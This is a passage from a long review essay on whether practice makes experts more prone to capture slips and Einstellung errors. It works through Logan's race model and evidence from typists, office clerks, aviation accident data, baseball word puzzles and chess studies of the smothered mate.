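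The formula simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 100). The odds of capture therefore rise in proportion to practice, but the probability levels off. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 raises it only from 91% to 99%. An experimenter who compares well-practised people with extremely well-practised people might find almost no difference even if the theory is true. The example also doesn't depend on exponential times. If the traces and the check have Weibull times with the same shape, only the constant 100 changes.

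### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the chance that the wrong routine prevails when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. In the rows where the check speeds up, its rate is 2 per second after 10 trials and rises with further trials.

| Assumption | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Check speeds up with the square root of practice | 9% | 24% | 50% |
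| Check speeds up in proportion to practice | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Person practises the exception as often as the routine | 8% | 33% | 48% |
| Person has half a second to stop the action | 3% | 18% | 33% |

The strength claim holds only if practice speeds up the routine more than the check. If both speed up equally, practice makes no difference, and if the check speeds up more, practice protects people from capture. Logan assumed that the algorithm never speeds up, though he thought this was unlikely in general. In one of his experiments, participants got slightly faster even with new items. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argue that adults may do small sums by counting that has become fast and automatic. If they are right, a slow step-by-step procedure can speed up a great deal.

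A check improves only if people carry it out, though. Someone who has driven straight home 1,000 times has practised the route, but not checking whether tonight is different. A nurse who reads the label before every dose practises the check along with the routine.

If people practise the exception, it builds up its own traces, which also race to produce the right action. When both are practised equally, the routine's chance of winning still rises but can never exceed one half. The order of practice also matters. If someone performs only the routine for 100 trials and then only the exception for 900, her risk of capture falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent over those 900 trials, although the routine is as strong as before. The strength claim can therefore be true of each routine even when experience as a whole makes people less prone to capture.

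Another of Logan's experiments suggests that conflicting practice does leave old traces in place. Some participants alternated between judging whether strings of letters were words and judging whether they were pronounceable. Those who began with word judgements gained less from repetition than people who made word judgements throughout, yet they estimated how often they had seen each string just as accurately. They seem to have kept the memories but got less use out of them. (An AI policy may differ here, since it keeps no separate trace of each trial.)

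In the last row of the table, the check has another half second to finish after the routine finishes first, before the action becomes irreversible. With exponential finishing times, the check fails to finish in that half second 37 per cent of the time, however long it has already been running. Errors still rise with practice, but they never exceed 37 per cent. If the check has a full extra second, they never exceed 14 per cent.

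Many skilled actions can be stopped in this way. Logan cites evidence that people can often stop typing or speaking within a keystroke or a syllable of an error or a stop signal. He thought automatic actions were a little harder to control only because they are faster and leave less time to stop them. If practice speeds up the action as well as the retrieval, the half second will shrink, leaving less protection.

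### What experiments can test

If the race model is roughly right, capture errors should increase as the routine is practised, provided that the check and the exception don't get the same practice. A good experiment would therefore train only the routine and include people with only a little practice, since differences among the highly practised may be too small to see.

Capture should also rise with time pressure. Suppose a person has to respond at a fixed moment, as in later forced-response experiments, and gives the practised response if it is ready and the check isn't. With the rates in the example, a person responding at 0.3 seconds gives the wrong practised response 25 per cent of the time after 100 practice trials and 55 per cent after 1,000. At two seconds, both figures are below 2 per cent. If the limit is extremely short, even the routine isn't ready, and people have to guess.

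The similarity of the cues should matter too. Norman and Shallice's model implies this directly, because a schema gains more activation the better the situation matches its triggers. Logan's theory as he wrote it doesn't, because he treated two stimuli as either identical or entirely different, so a slightly unfamiliar junction would retrieve no traces. He acknowledged that the theory would have to change to deal with similarity. The simplest change is to let a similar cue retrieve a fraction of the traces. A cue that retrieves a tenth of 1,000 traces then has the same effect as one that retrieves all of 100, and the routine wins half the time. In this version practice and similarity multiply, so the more someone has practised a routine, the less a new situation needs to resemble the old one to set it off.

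## The 1990s: counting the errors of novices and experts at work

Testing the share claim and the rate claim requires counting the errors of experienced and inexperienced people who do the same kind of work. Typing is convenient for this because a computer can record every keystroke. *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing* (Grudin, 1983) compared six professional typists with beginners from a high school typing class. The professionals copied magazine articles at 61 to 90 words a minute, after being told to type for speed and not worry about errors. The beginners typed about 20 words a minute. Many of their errors came from an exercise that about 70 of them did six weeks into the course, two weeks after they were introduced to the last letters of the keyboard.

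Grudin sorted errors by what appeared on the page: a wrong letter, an extra letter, a missing letter or two transposed letters. Beginners had an error rate of 3.2 per cent, while the professionals' rates ranged from 0.4 to 1.9 per cent. He reported each kind as a percentage of all errors, but multiplying by the error rates gives its frequency per 1,000 characters.

| Kind of error | Beginners | Professionals (average of six) |
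|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 24 | 1.7 |
| Insertion | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Omission | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Transposition | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| All errors, including other kinds | 32 | 9.5 |

Substitutions almost vanished with skill, while omissions hardly changed. Insertions were more frequent among the professionals, but this gives the rate claim little support, because one typist made more than half of them. Without that typist, the professionals' average falls to 2.7, about the same as for beginners. Most of the insertions Grudin examined on videotape were misstrokes, in which one finger hit two keys. Another typist sometimes struck *k* by accident, but only just before typing a *p* at the start of a word, because one finger skimmed the *k* on its way back from the space bar. Such errors come from fast, overlapping movements, not from a stronger routine taking over from the intended one.

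The substitutions reveal more about capture. Typists who hit the key next to the right one had usually chosen the wrong finger and then used it accurately. Videotapes showed that in 42 of 44 such errors by beginners, and 22 of 25 by professionals, the finger that struck the wrong key was the one that normally strikes it. Beginners also confused their hands, typing *d* for *k* because the two letters are typed by the same finger on opposite hands. These mirror-image errors made up 16 per cent of beginners' substitutions but only 4 per cent of professionals', close to the 3 per cent expected by chance.

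When typists confused two neighbouring keys, the more common letter tended to replace the rarer one, even after Grudin allowed for how often each letter came up. This happened in 31 of 38 pairs of keys for beginners and 18 of 24 for professionals. It looks like the strength claim on the scale of a single keystroke, although Grudin pointed out that recent use could explain it as well as frequent use. The bias was no greater in the professionals, despite their years of extra practice. That isn't surprising if responses race each other, because ordinary typing increases the practice of both letters in roughly the same proportion.

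Grudin also found errors by professional typists that resembled capture by a longer sequence. One typed "Even Experts" for "Even experts", apparently repeating the capital from the word before. Another, copying a sentence about chewing everything carefully, typed "nevery gulp" for "never gulp". Grudin didn't say how many such errors there were, so we can't tell from his figures whether capture errors become more frequent with skill.

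### Clerical workers at their computers

Typing is a narrow skill, and almost nobody makes a knowledge-based mistake at it after the first few weeks. Office work with computers leaves more room for both ignorance and habit. In *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992) observed 174 clerical workers in 12 companies at work and asked them about their experience. The experts made fewer knowledge errors (roughly, knowledge-based mistakes) than the novices, but no fewer errors of other kinds. They also spent less time dealing with the errors they made.

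The researchers measured expertise in three ways: how long each employee had worked with a computer, how many programs they knew, and how much of the day they spent at the computer. The three measures led to different results. A clerk who had opened the same program for twenty minutes a day over ten years, for example, would count as an expert by the first measure only. Someone hired six months ago to enter data all day may have had more practice. When the researchers grouped the employees statistically, they got four groups (occasional users, frequent users, beginners and general users) that don't fit on a single scale from novice to expert.

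The measures also have different implications for capture. Hours at the computer come closest to measuring repetition. Knowing many programs should reduce errors from ignorance, but it could also create conflicts, since the same key may save a file in one program and delete a line in another. A study that used only one of these measures might reach a different conclusion about expertise than a study that used another.

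Prümper and colleagues' results fit the share claim. If experts made about as many errors as novices but fewer of them were knowledge errors, other kinds must have made up a larger fraction. But some of those could have been misapplied rules rather than slips. Finding no difference in the number of errors also doesn't prove that there was none, particularly when people do different jobs and their errors vary widely for reasons unrelated to experience.

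A companion study by Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993), *Error handling in office work with computers*, gives a better idea of how much time and help such errors require. They observed 198 clerical employees in 11 companies and seven small firms in Germany, and analysed 1,155 errors that two raters had independently put in the same category, just under six per person. The employees spent about 10 per cent of their computer time handling errors. Although their tasks were largely routine, they turned to a colleague, an advisory service, a help menu or a manual for more than 11 per cent of the errors. Handling time and the need for help varied with the kind of error. Employees who spent longer handling errors also tended to show more signs of emotional strain.

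So a simple count of errors is a poor measure of the benefits of expertise. Two clerks may each make six errors in a morning, but one may fix them by pressing "undo" six times while the other spends half an hour looking for a lost file. Requiring two raters to agree makes the categories more trustworthy, but raters probably find it hardest to agree about errors on the border between habit and false belief, like that of the nurse who gave the patient his old painkiller. These errors matter a lot to the study of capture.

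### Errors per task and errors per hour

As people gain skill, slips can make up a larger share of their errors even though they slip less often. Suppose that for every 1,000 tasks, novices make 50 slips and 50 knowledge errors, while experts make 36 slips and 4 knowledge errors. Slips rise from 50 per cent of errors to 90 per cent, but the slip rate falls from 5 per cent of tasks to 3.6 per cent. The share rises because practice removed 92 per cent of the knowledge errors but only 28 per cent of the slips.

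When knowledge errors are rare, the share of errors that are slips changes little even if the slip rate changes a lot. If the experts still made 4 knowledge errors per 1,000 tasks, slips would be 83 per cent of their errors if they made 20 slips and 95 per cent if they made 80. A researcher who knew only that about nine in ten of the experts' errors were slips couldn't tell whether they slipped less than half as often as novices or 60 per cent more often. Reason's pooled shares had the same limitation.

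It also matters whether the error rate is per task or per hour, because experts work faster. For example, novices might complete 20 tasks an hour and experts 50.

| Invented example | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Slips per 1,000 tasks | 50 | 36 |
| Knowledge errors per 1,000 tasks | 50 | 4 |
| Slips as a share of errors | 50% | 90% |
| Hours needed for 1,000 tasks | 50 | 20 |
| Slips per hour | 1.0 | 1.8 |
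| Knowledge errors per hour | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All errors per hour | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Someone who watched both groups for a morning would see experts make as many errors as novices but fewer knowledge errors, as Prümper and colleagues reported. Their surprising result is therefore compatible with experts being less likely to slip on any given task, though the example doesn't show that the experts they studied were this much faster.

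Grudin's professional typists made less than a third as many errors per character as the beginners. But they typed about four times as fast, so if his error rates are percentages of characters, the professionals averaged 3.7 errors a minute and the beginners 3.2. An office manager with a fixed number of letters to send would be right to prefer the professionals, though someone correcting an hour's typing would have slightly more errors to fix in a professional's work than in a beginner's.

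For the claim about rates, it is better to count slips per task than per hour, but the number of tasks is still only a rough measure of opportunities to slip. A novice may have to work out half of the 1,000 tasks step by step, which leaves fewer routine ones. If 500 of the novices' tasks and 950 of the experts' are routine, and all the slips occur in routine tasks, then novices slip on 10 per cent of their opportunities and experts on 3.8 per cent, a steeper fall than the figures per task suggested. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by giving everyone the same routine and interrupting it at the same points, but people who study errors at work can't control the opportunities.

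### Harder work and caught errors

Experts often do different work from novices, as well as more of it. AVweb's *homebuilt accidents captains vs fledglings* compares accidents in amateur-built aircraft by the pilot's licence. Among pilots with an airline licence, the highest grade, loss of directional control on landing made up more than 40 per cent of the accidents in which the pilot mishandled the aircraft. In 14 of these 19 cases the aircraft was a taildragger, which has its third wheel under the tail instead of the nose and is harder to keep straight on the ground. Taildraggers were involved in almost 60 per cent of the airline-rated pilots' accidents and less than 40 per cent of the private pilots' accidents.

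The obvious explanation is that experienced pilots choose more difficult aircraft. Capture could also contribute, since an airline pilot has made thousands of landings in aircraft with a nose wheel, which tolerate mistakes that a taildragger doesn't. Accident counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. Only two of the 14 pilots seem to have been on their first or second flight in the aircraft, and four had over 100 hours in the type, so unfamiliarity with the aircraft can't explain most of the cases.

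Experts may also catch more of their errors before anyone else sees them. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes several earlier experiments on error detection. Allwood had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. They noticed 87 per cent of their errors of execution, which are much like slips, but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method. Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people search a database over four sessions. They made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them. They got better at noticing errors with practice, as they became clearer about what they intended and made more use of feedback.

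This can badly distort any record that leaves out corrected errors. In the invented example, suppose novices catch 60 per cent of their slips and experts catch 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 tasks, 20 of the novices' slips remain and fewer than four of the experts'. Novices then appear to slip more than five times as often as experts, when the real ratio is 1.4. If the experts catch none of their four knowledge errors, slips will make up less than half of their recorded errors, although they were 90 per cent of the errors they made.

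Detection can change how an error is classified. Typists usually notice an error within one or two letters and stop. Grudin suggested that someone who starts to type a pair of letters too early, and stops after the first, leaves what looks like a single inserted letter. Some of the professionals' insertions might therefore be the beginnings of larger errors they had cut short.

### Who files a report

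Researchers in aviation and medicine often rely on people's reports of their own errors, but people report very few of them. Alexander cites a 1962 hospital study by Barker, in which an observer counted 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. Barker estimated that about 51,000 errors occurred over a year, while staff had filed 36 reports.

Alexander analysed 245 reports by airline crews to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American database. Lapses accounted for 41 per cent of the errors, mistakes for 39 per cent and slips for only 20 per cent. In one of the slips, a captain cleared to descend to 8,000 feet meant to enter that altitude but entered 3,000. Alexander thought slips were scarce because pilots usually correct them before anything worth reporting happens. The reported slips fit this explanation, since air traffic controllers detected 26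 of the 43 for which she could tell who noticed, and the pilot who had made the slip detected only six.

The pilots who file reports aren't a random sample either. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, which matters most to pilots who fly for a living. Commercial pilots file about 70 per cent of the reports. They also fly far more than most private pilots, so they would be over-represented even if every pilot were equally willing to report.

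The proportions also depend on how the analyst classifies the errors. Alexander classified each report twice, once as a slip, lapse or mistake, and once by Rasmussen's levels. Reason's scheme treats slips and lapses as equivalent to skill-based errors, but she classed 61 per cent of the reports as slips or lapses and 76 per cent as skill-based. She must have classed some errors as mistakes the first time and as skill-based the second. The difference of 15 percentage points is as large as many differences that researchers would like to attribute to experience.

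### Ten years of aircraft accidents

Despite these problems, aviation authorities have a record of how much people fly, which most error researchers lack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Human factors analysis of Australian aviation accidents* (2007) covers Australian and American accidents from 1993 to 2002. Investigators had identified at least one unsafe act by the crew in 1,404 of the 2,025 Australian accidents and 13,700 of the 18,961 American ones. Analysts sorted these acts with a system derived from Reason's work, in which one accident can involve more than one type of error. Skill-based errors featured in 84 per cent of the Australian accidents and 77 per cent of the American ones. Decision errors, which are similar to mistakes, featured in 33 and 29 per cent.

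The bureau broke the errors down by the kind of flying, but not by the pilot's experience. Airline pilots as a group have much more training and practice than pilots in general aviation, which includes private flying, business flying and flying lessons. The rates in the table are the number of American accidents divided by the hours flown. The last column treats skill-based and decision errors as if they were the only two kinds.

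| Kind of flying (United States) | Skill-based accidents per million hours | Decision-error accidents per million hours | Skill-based share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aviation | 39.8 | 14.9 | 73% |
| Charter and commuter flights | 11.3 | 6.8 | 62% |
| Airlines | 0.40 | 0.33 | 55% |
| Agricultural flying | 43.3 | 10.4 | 81% |

If we treat airline pilots as experts and general aviation pilots as novices, both the share claim and the rate claim fail. The skill-based share is lower for the airlines, and the rate per hour is lower by a factor of about 100. Charter and commuter flights, also flown by professionals, fall in between. In the Australian figures, charter and commuter flights also rank below general aviation. Over ten years, Australian airlines had only two accidents that involved a skill-based error, too few for a useful comparison.

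Experience can't account for all of that difference. An airliner has two pilots, who can catch each other's errors, and more equipment to warn them. Accidents happen most often during landing, and an airliner on a long flight makes fewer landings per hour than a student practising them. The hours flown are also uncertain. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2005 that the survey behind the estimates for general aviation and charter flying was probably inaccurate. No plausible correction to the hours would account for a hundredfold difference, but the figures can't show how much of it comes from practice.

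Agricultural pilots show why the table shouldn't be read as a scale of expertise. They fly for a living and repeat much the same manoeuvres every day, yet they have about as many skill-based accidents per hour as general aviation pilots. Part of the reason must be that they work close to the ground, usually alone. The ATSB also suggested that distractions in the cockpit could stop them from monitoring speed and height. Their high skill-based share fits the share claim's prediction for very practised people, but it would also be expected if low flying turns small lapses of attention into crashes.

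The mix of errors an analyst finds depends on how serious an accident must be to be counted. In Australia, skill-based errors featured in 85 per cent of non-fatal accidents and 77 per cent of fatal ones, while decision errors featured in 32 per cent of non-fatal accidents and 43 per cent of fatal ones. In the United States, decision errors featured in 29 per cent of both groups.

The results may also depend on who the analysts are. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* compares how pilots with many and few flying hours applied the same classification system. The experienced pilots were more inclined to trace causes to supervisors and organisations. The Australian bureau had its analysts work in pairs, and their coding of 104 American accidents agreed fairly well with the original American coding (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement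 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The most serious problem for the share claim is that the analysts' "skill-based" category combines slips with poor technique. It includes a pilot who sets off along a familiar route instead of the one he intended, which is the same kind of error as Norman's missed turn. But the bureau's typical examples also include badly judged landings and failures to maintain airspeed. A student who lands hard because she hasn't yet learned to judge her height is making a beginner's error. Like the novice gymnast, she hasn't slipped, but her error is counted in the same category as an airline captain's forgotten checklist item.

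This could reverse the result. If poor technique accounted for more than about 55 per cent of the 9,485 general aviation accidents in that column, and for none of the 63 airline accidents, slips and lapses would be a larger share for the airline pilots, as the share claim predicts. The accident data therefore can't settle that claim. The correction helps the rate claim much less, because even without 55 per cent of their skill-based accidents, general aviation pilots would still have about 45 times as many per hour as airline pilots.

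## 1989 to 2010: experts who apply a familiar solution that does not fit

Experts' mistakes are easier to study in puzzles than in real flights, because nobody can rerun a flight to see whether a beginner would have made a better decision than an experienced pilot. With a puzzle, the experimenter knows the best answer, can give it to people of different skill, and can change the puzzle so that the familiar answer no longer works. If people then find the better answer, they were able to find it all along, and the familiar one had kept them from it.

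In the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, a person fails to find a better or correct solution because a familiar one comes to mind first. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with imaginary water jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) works through one problem in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 to leave 106, and then pour off 3 twice.

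After several problems that worked the same way, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The old method works here (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much quicker to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, over 80 per cent of the participants missed the quicker method after five practice problems. Luchins then set a problem that only the quick method could solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, for example, the old method gives 42. This time 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a control group who had skipped the practice problems. (Researchers have since borrowed this design to test language models.)

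As in Shiffrin and Schneider's reversals, people did worse with experience than without it. But solving five problems takes only a few minutes and doesn't make anyone an expert. The effect may depend more on how recently people had used the method than on how well they had learned it, so Luchins's result doesn't show what years of practice do.

### Bridge players and baseball fans

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested the idea by having expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were perceptual, while others altered the deeper structure of the game. The experts had more trouble than the novices in adapting to the deep changes, but less trouble with the perceptual ones. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes the change that troubled the experts as a new procedure for bidding, the auction that comes before the cards are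 played.

The experts still played the altered game better than the novices did, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose that experts fall from 90 points to 70 and novices from 50 to 45. The experts could have lost more simply because they had more knowledge that no longer applied. They would be rigid only if their old habits also got in the way of new ones. A different objection, from Bilalić and colleagues, is that bridge with new rules is a new game in which nobody is an expert. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that experts are rigid within their own field. It is less of a problem for the strength claim, since any conflict test has to change something.

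Other studies reported that novices did better than experts, though not all of these findings were reliable. In a 1995 study by Hecht and Proffitt, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, but a better controlled replication found the opposite. Wiley also cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues, in which people read about a new tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly. This task is closer to ordinary work than judging tilted containers, and the law clearly conflicted with what the accountants normally did.

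Wiley's own experiments used word puzzles in which the solver sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with each of them. For KNIFE, BLUE and COTTAGE, the answer is CHEESE. Some of the puzzles were designed to mislead people who knew about baseball. PLATE, BROKEN and SHOT suggest HOME to a baseball fan, because the batter stands at home plate. HOME also goes with BROKEN, as in "broken home", but it doesn't go with SHOT, and the correct answer is GLASS.

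*When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that baseball novices solved about four in ten of these puzzles in the earlier work, while baseball experts solved about two in ten. Warning the experts not to use their baseball knowledge didn't help. A break alone between attempts helped only the novices, and the experts improved only if they got hints about the solution during the break. So the wrong word seems to have come to the experts' minds whether they wanted it or not, much as the old targets drew the attention of Shiffrin and Schneider's participants.

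Working with a partner also helped. Wiley and Jolly gave ten baseball puzzles to seven pairs of novices, seven pairs of fans and seven mixed pairs. The novice pairs and the fan pairs each solved about six puzzles, while the mixed pairs solved about eight. If a novice who solves four and a fan who solves two pooled their answers, and their successes were independent, they would get about five. Fans supplied roughly half of the correct answers in the mixed pairs. Pairs that included a fan were more likely to say the baseball word aloud, and Wiley and Jolly suggest that hearing it may have helped the fan see that it did not lead to the solution. The samples are small, though, and the solo scores come from different participants.

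The "experts" were students who scored above 15 on a 45-item quiz about baseball, so the term overstates their skill. The puzzles were also designed so that baseball knowledge could only hurt. Knowing the game brings to mind the wrong answer, HOME, without helping anyone find the correct one, GLASS. In most real fields, the practice that teaches a common solution also teaches some of the rarer ones.

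### The smothered mate

Chess is such a field, with the further advantage that every serious player has a rating. Pertti Saariluoma adapted the water-jar design to chess in 1990. His players solved four problems by smothered mate, a famous tactic in which White gives up the queen to force a black piece onto the king's last escape square, then checkmates with a knight. In the next position the smothered mate still worked, but there were two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 players missed both. He then gave them practice problems that used one of the shorter wins. When they saw the position again, they found the win they had just practised but still missed the other.

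Saariluoma told his players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look for a second one. Most of them were also fairly weak compared with chess masters, and he didn't check whether those who missed the shorter wins could have found them otherwise. Bilalić and colleagues did check this. They recruited 34 players, from candidate masters to grandmasters, gave them unlimited time, and asked for the shortest way to win. They also dropped the practice problems, because every good player already knows the smothered mate.

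In their chess position, White can force a smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three. Both lines begin with the same queen check and split at White's second move, much as Norman's two routes split at a junction. In a second version of the position, a black bishop stands on a different square and guards the square the knight needs for the smothered mate, so only the three-move win remains.

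All 34 players saw the smothered mate first, and all said they then looked for a shorter solution. All six grandmasters found one, as did three of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters did. Everyone who had failed then solved the version without the smothered mate, although the candidate masters took two minutes on average.

The players who failed searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up, about as long as the successful players took to find the answer, so effort doesn't explain the difference. Other experts didn't expect this result. Twelve of them saw both solutions and guessed that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the short one, and one said that "No Master would miss" it.

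### Where the players looked

To find out what players were doing during those seconds, the same researchers recorded the eye movements of two new groups of candidate masters. Their research paper, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), has the same title as the later magazine article. None of the players who saw the position with both solutions found the shorter mate. All of the players who saw only the version without the smothered mate solved it.

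Some squares matter only for the smothered mate and others only for the short one, so the researchers could compare how long players looked at each. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report the results in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). Players who had found the smothered mate kept looking at its squares throughout, even while they said they were searching for an alternative, and spent little time on the squares needed for the short mate. Players in the other group at first looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then turned to the key squares shortly before they announced the answer.

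When the researchers told players that the short mate had also been available in the first position, one replied, "No, it is impossible." He thought it must have been a different problem. The effect persisted even after the smothered mate was removed. Players who had first seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to solve the one without the smothered mate, while comparable players who had not seen the first position took 37.

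Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to whatever supports it, so the search confirms what the player already believes. The recordings show that the players' own reports of an open search were wrong. It is less clear whether looking in the wrong place caused them to fail. People tend to look at what they are thinking about, so a player who can think only of the smothered mate will look at its squares for that reason alone.

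Bilalić and McLeod recount that Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold repeated the test in 2013 with 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar sequence was good but second best, players who had settled on it rarely looked at the squares that would have led them to the better one. When the familiar sequence was an obvious blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A familiar idea is most likely to mislead players when it works or seems to work, because they get no sign that anything is wrong.

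### How much the familiar solution cost

Bilalić and colleagues measured the loss by asking how weak a player would have to be to do equally badly without the distraction. On the rating scale they used, the average player has 1500 points and the standard deviation is 200. They gave the version without the smothered mate to 24 weaker players, from class C (around average) to class A (about 1900).

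In a second experiment, 36 new experts had five minutes to find the best move in each of five more ordinary positions. Four of these were hard enough to show a difference between the groups. The table compares experts whose positions contained the familiar solution with players rated about 600 points lower whose positions did not.

| Problem | Experts, familiar solution present | Weaker players, familiar solution removed |
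|---|---|---|
| Smothered mate | International masters: 50% | Class A: 63% |
| Smothered mate | Masters: 18% | Class B: 13% |
| Smothered mate | Candidate masters: 0% | Class C: 0% |
| Four other positions | Grandmasters and international masters: 92% | Class A: 91% |
| Four other positions | Masters: 69% | Class B: 66% |
| Four other positions | Candidate masters: 35% | Class C: 47% |

The familiar solution therefore lowered the experts' performance by about 600 rating points, or three standard deviations. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about three points in a hundred games. The estimate is rough for the smothered mate because the groups had between six and 11 players and two of the groups scored zero. The other four positions are better evidence and yield a similar estimate.

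In one of those four positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss rather than just being second best. All the players noticed that move first. A quarter of the top group, a third of the masters and most of the candidate masters failed to find the right move.

### Does more skill mean more rigidity?

Stronger players missed the better solution less often at every step up the scale, the opposite of what we would expect if skill made people more rigid. Ignorance did not protect players at any level below candidate master. The researchers tried the smothered-mate position on a number of weaker players, and every one failed to find the short mate. Candidate masters did as badly as average players only when the average players were given an easier version.

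In the four ordinary positions, strong players were more likely to see the best move at once. The top group did so half the time and candidate masters 9 per cent of the time. Strong players were also better at recovering when they missed it at first. Excluding the position in which nobody saw the best move immediately, the top group recovered in 11 of 12 cases, the masters in 13 of 24 and the candidate masters in 11 of 32.

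A third experiment tested 12 chess players who specialized in one opening. In the first position, a standard plan was right. In the second, one bishop stood on a different square, which made the plan wrong. All 12 knew this and answered both correctly. In the third, the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan right again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other seven players did. Most of them had thought of the plan and rejected it. Their mistake was to apply a learned exception to the routine as mechanically as other people apply the routine itself.

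Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the inflexibility of experts is partly real, but "the greater the level of expertise, the more of a myth it becomes". This is true of how often players fail, but it doesn't mean that the familiar solution interferes less with a grandmaster's thinking. In the table, the loss is about 600 points at every level, including the top. A grandmaster who loses 600 points still plays like a good class A player, and most class A players could solve the smothered-mate problem without the distraction. If each of the six grandmasters had had only class A's chance of solving it, all six would have succeeded about 6 per cent of the time. They therefore probably lost somewhat less than 600 points on that problem, but six players are too few to say much more. Bilalić and McLeod later wrote that grandmasters also failed when the position was tricky enough.

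Stronger players may do better because they know the rare solution better. A grandmaster has seen more smothered mates than a candidate master, and more of the unusual mates too, so in Logan's terms the grandmaster has more memory traces of both. Bilalić and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that it does not easily account for the players who saw the rare move first. If the common solution has more traces, it should usually win the race. They prefer the theory that experts store many finely distinguished patterns, so that a small detail of the position can call up the right one. The race model can accommodate this too, if similar cues can retrieve some of the traces.

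This also explains why the baseball and chess studies found opposite results. Baseball fans had practised only the response that misled them, while chess masters had also practised the alternative. Comparing grandmasters with candidate masters can't isolate the effect of practice, but it rules out the simple claim that the most skilled people are the most likely to get stuck.

### Mistakes that resemble capture errors

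Almost all of these errors are mistakes, not slips. The candidate master who announces the smothered mate means to announce it, but he wrongly believes it is the shortest win. Toner and colleagues therefore discuss the chess studies under errors of planning. In Reason's scheme, these errors are mostly rule-based mistakes, since the player applies a good rule ("with the pieces like this, play the smothered mate") where a better one exists. It would be a slip if a player saw the three-move mate, decided to play it, and then found that she had made the second move of the smothered mate instead.

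People also react differently to the two kinds of error. Norman readily recognized that he had come home without fish, but the chess players had to be told about their error, and at least one of them didn't believe it. This fits Reason's view that slips are easier to notice than mistakes.

Still, the chess errors resemble capture errors in several ways. A familiar cue automatically brings up a practised response, which gets in the way of a better one. In the smothered-mate problem, the familiar solution and the better one even start with the same move. The chess studies therefore provide some evidence of how strongly a practised idea competes with alternatives. They also show that attention alone isn't enough to overcome it, since these players were concentrating and had plenty of time.

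The grandmasters' success is harder to apply to Norman's slip. They checked their first idea by searching for a better move, which chess players practise in every game. At the junction, Norman only had to remember that he had already decided to buy fish. Being an excellent driver wouldn't obviously help with that, and a grandmaster driving home may be as likely as anyone to forget an errand.

The studies provide even less evidence on the share claim. Bilalić and colleagues cite Singley and Anderson's observation that most errors made by expert users of text editors were of this kind. As with Reason's pooled figures, this observation is of little use without a figure for novices.

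### Two kinds of expert

Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that chess positions vary endlessly, while some other skills are more repetitive, such as those of a musician who plays the same notes every time. They think their conclusion extends to more automatic skills, and mention expert table tennis players, who can adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. But such players practise adjusting their strokes, which is different from dropping one practised response in favour of another.

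Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki had proposed in 1986 that people can become experts in two ways. Routine experts are fast and accurate at familiar tasks but struggle when the task changes. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can alter them or invent new ones. Next Level Lab's *Adaptive Expertise* (2021), a review from Harvard, introduces the subject with the example of Malik, who has worked in manufacturing for ten years and knows how to make die-cast machine parts very well. Suppose his factory switches to a different alloy. If he has only learned which settings to use, he will have to start again or ask someone. If he knows what each setting does to the metal, he can work out new ones.

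Hatano's main example of routine expertise was mental calculation with an imaginary abacus, the subject of *Becoming an Expert in Mental Abacus Operation* (Hatano, 1988). Skilled operators can add long columns of figures very quickly by picturing the beads and moving them in their heads. In 1983 Hatano and Osawa found that leading operators could remember unusually long strings of digits, but only ordinary numbers of letters or names of fruit. This shows that their skill was narrow but not that it was rigid, because remembering letters doesn't conflict with anything an abacus operator has learned. A test that did conflict with their training might use an abacus whose beads had different values.

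Calling the grandmasters adaptive experts and the candidate masters routine ones explains nothing if the only evidence is that the grandmasters adapted. To test the distinction, a researcher would have to classify people beforehand, by how they trained or how well they could explain their methods, and then see who coped with the change.

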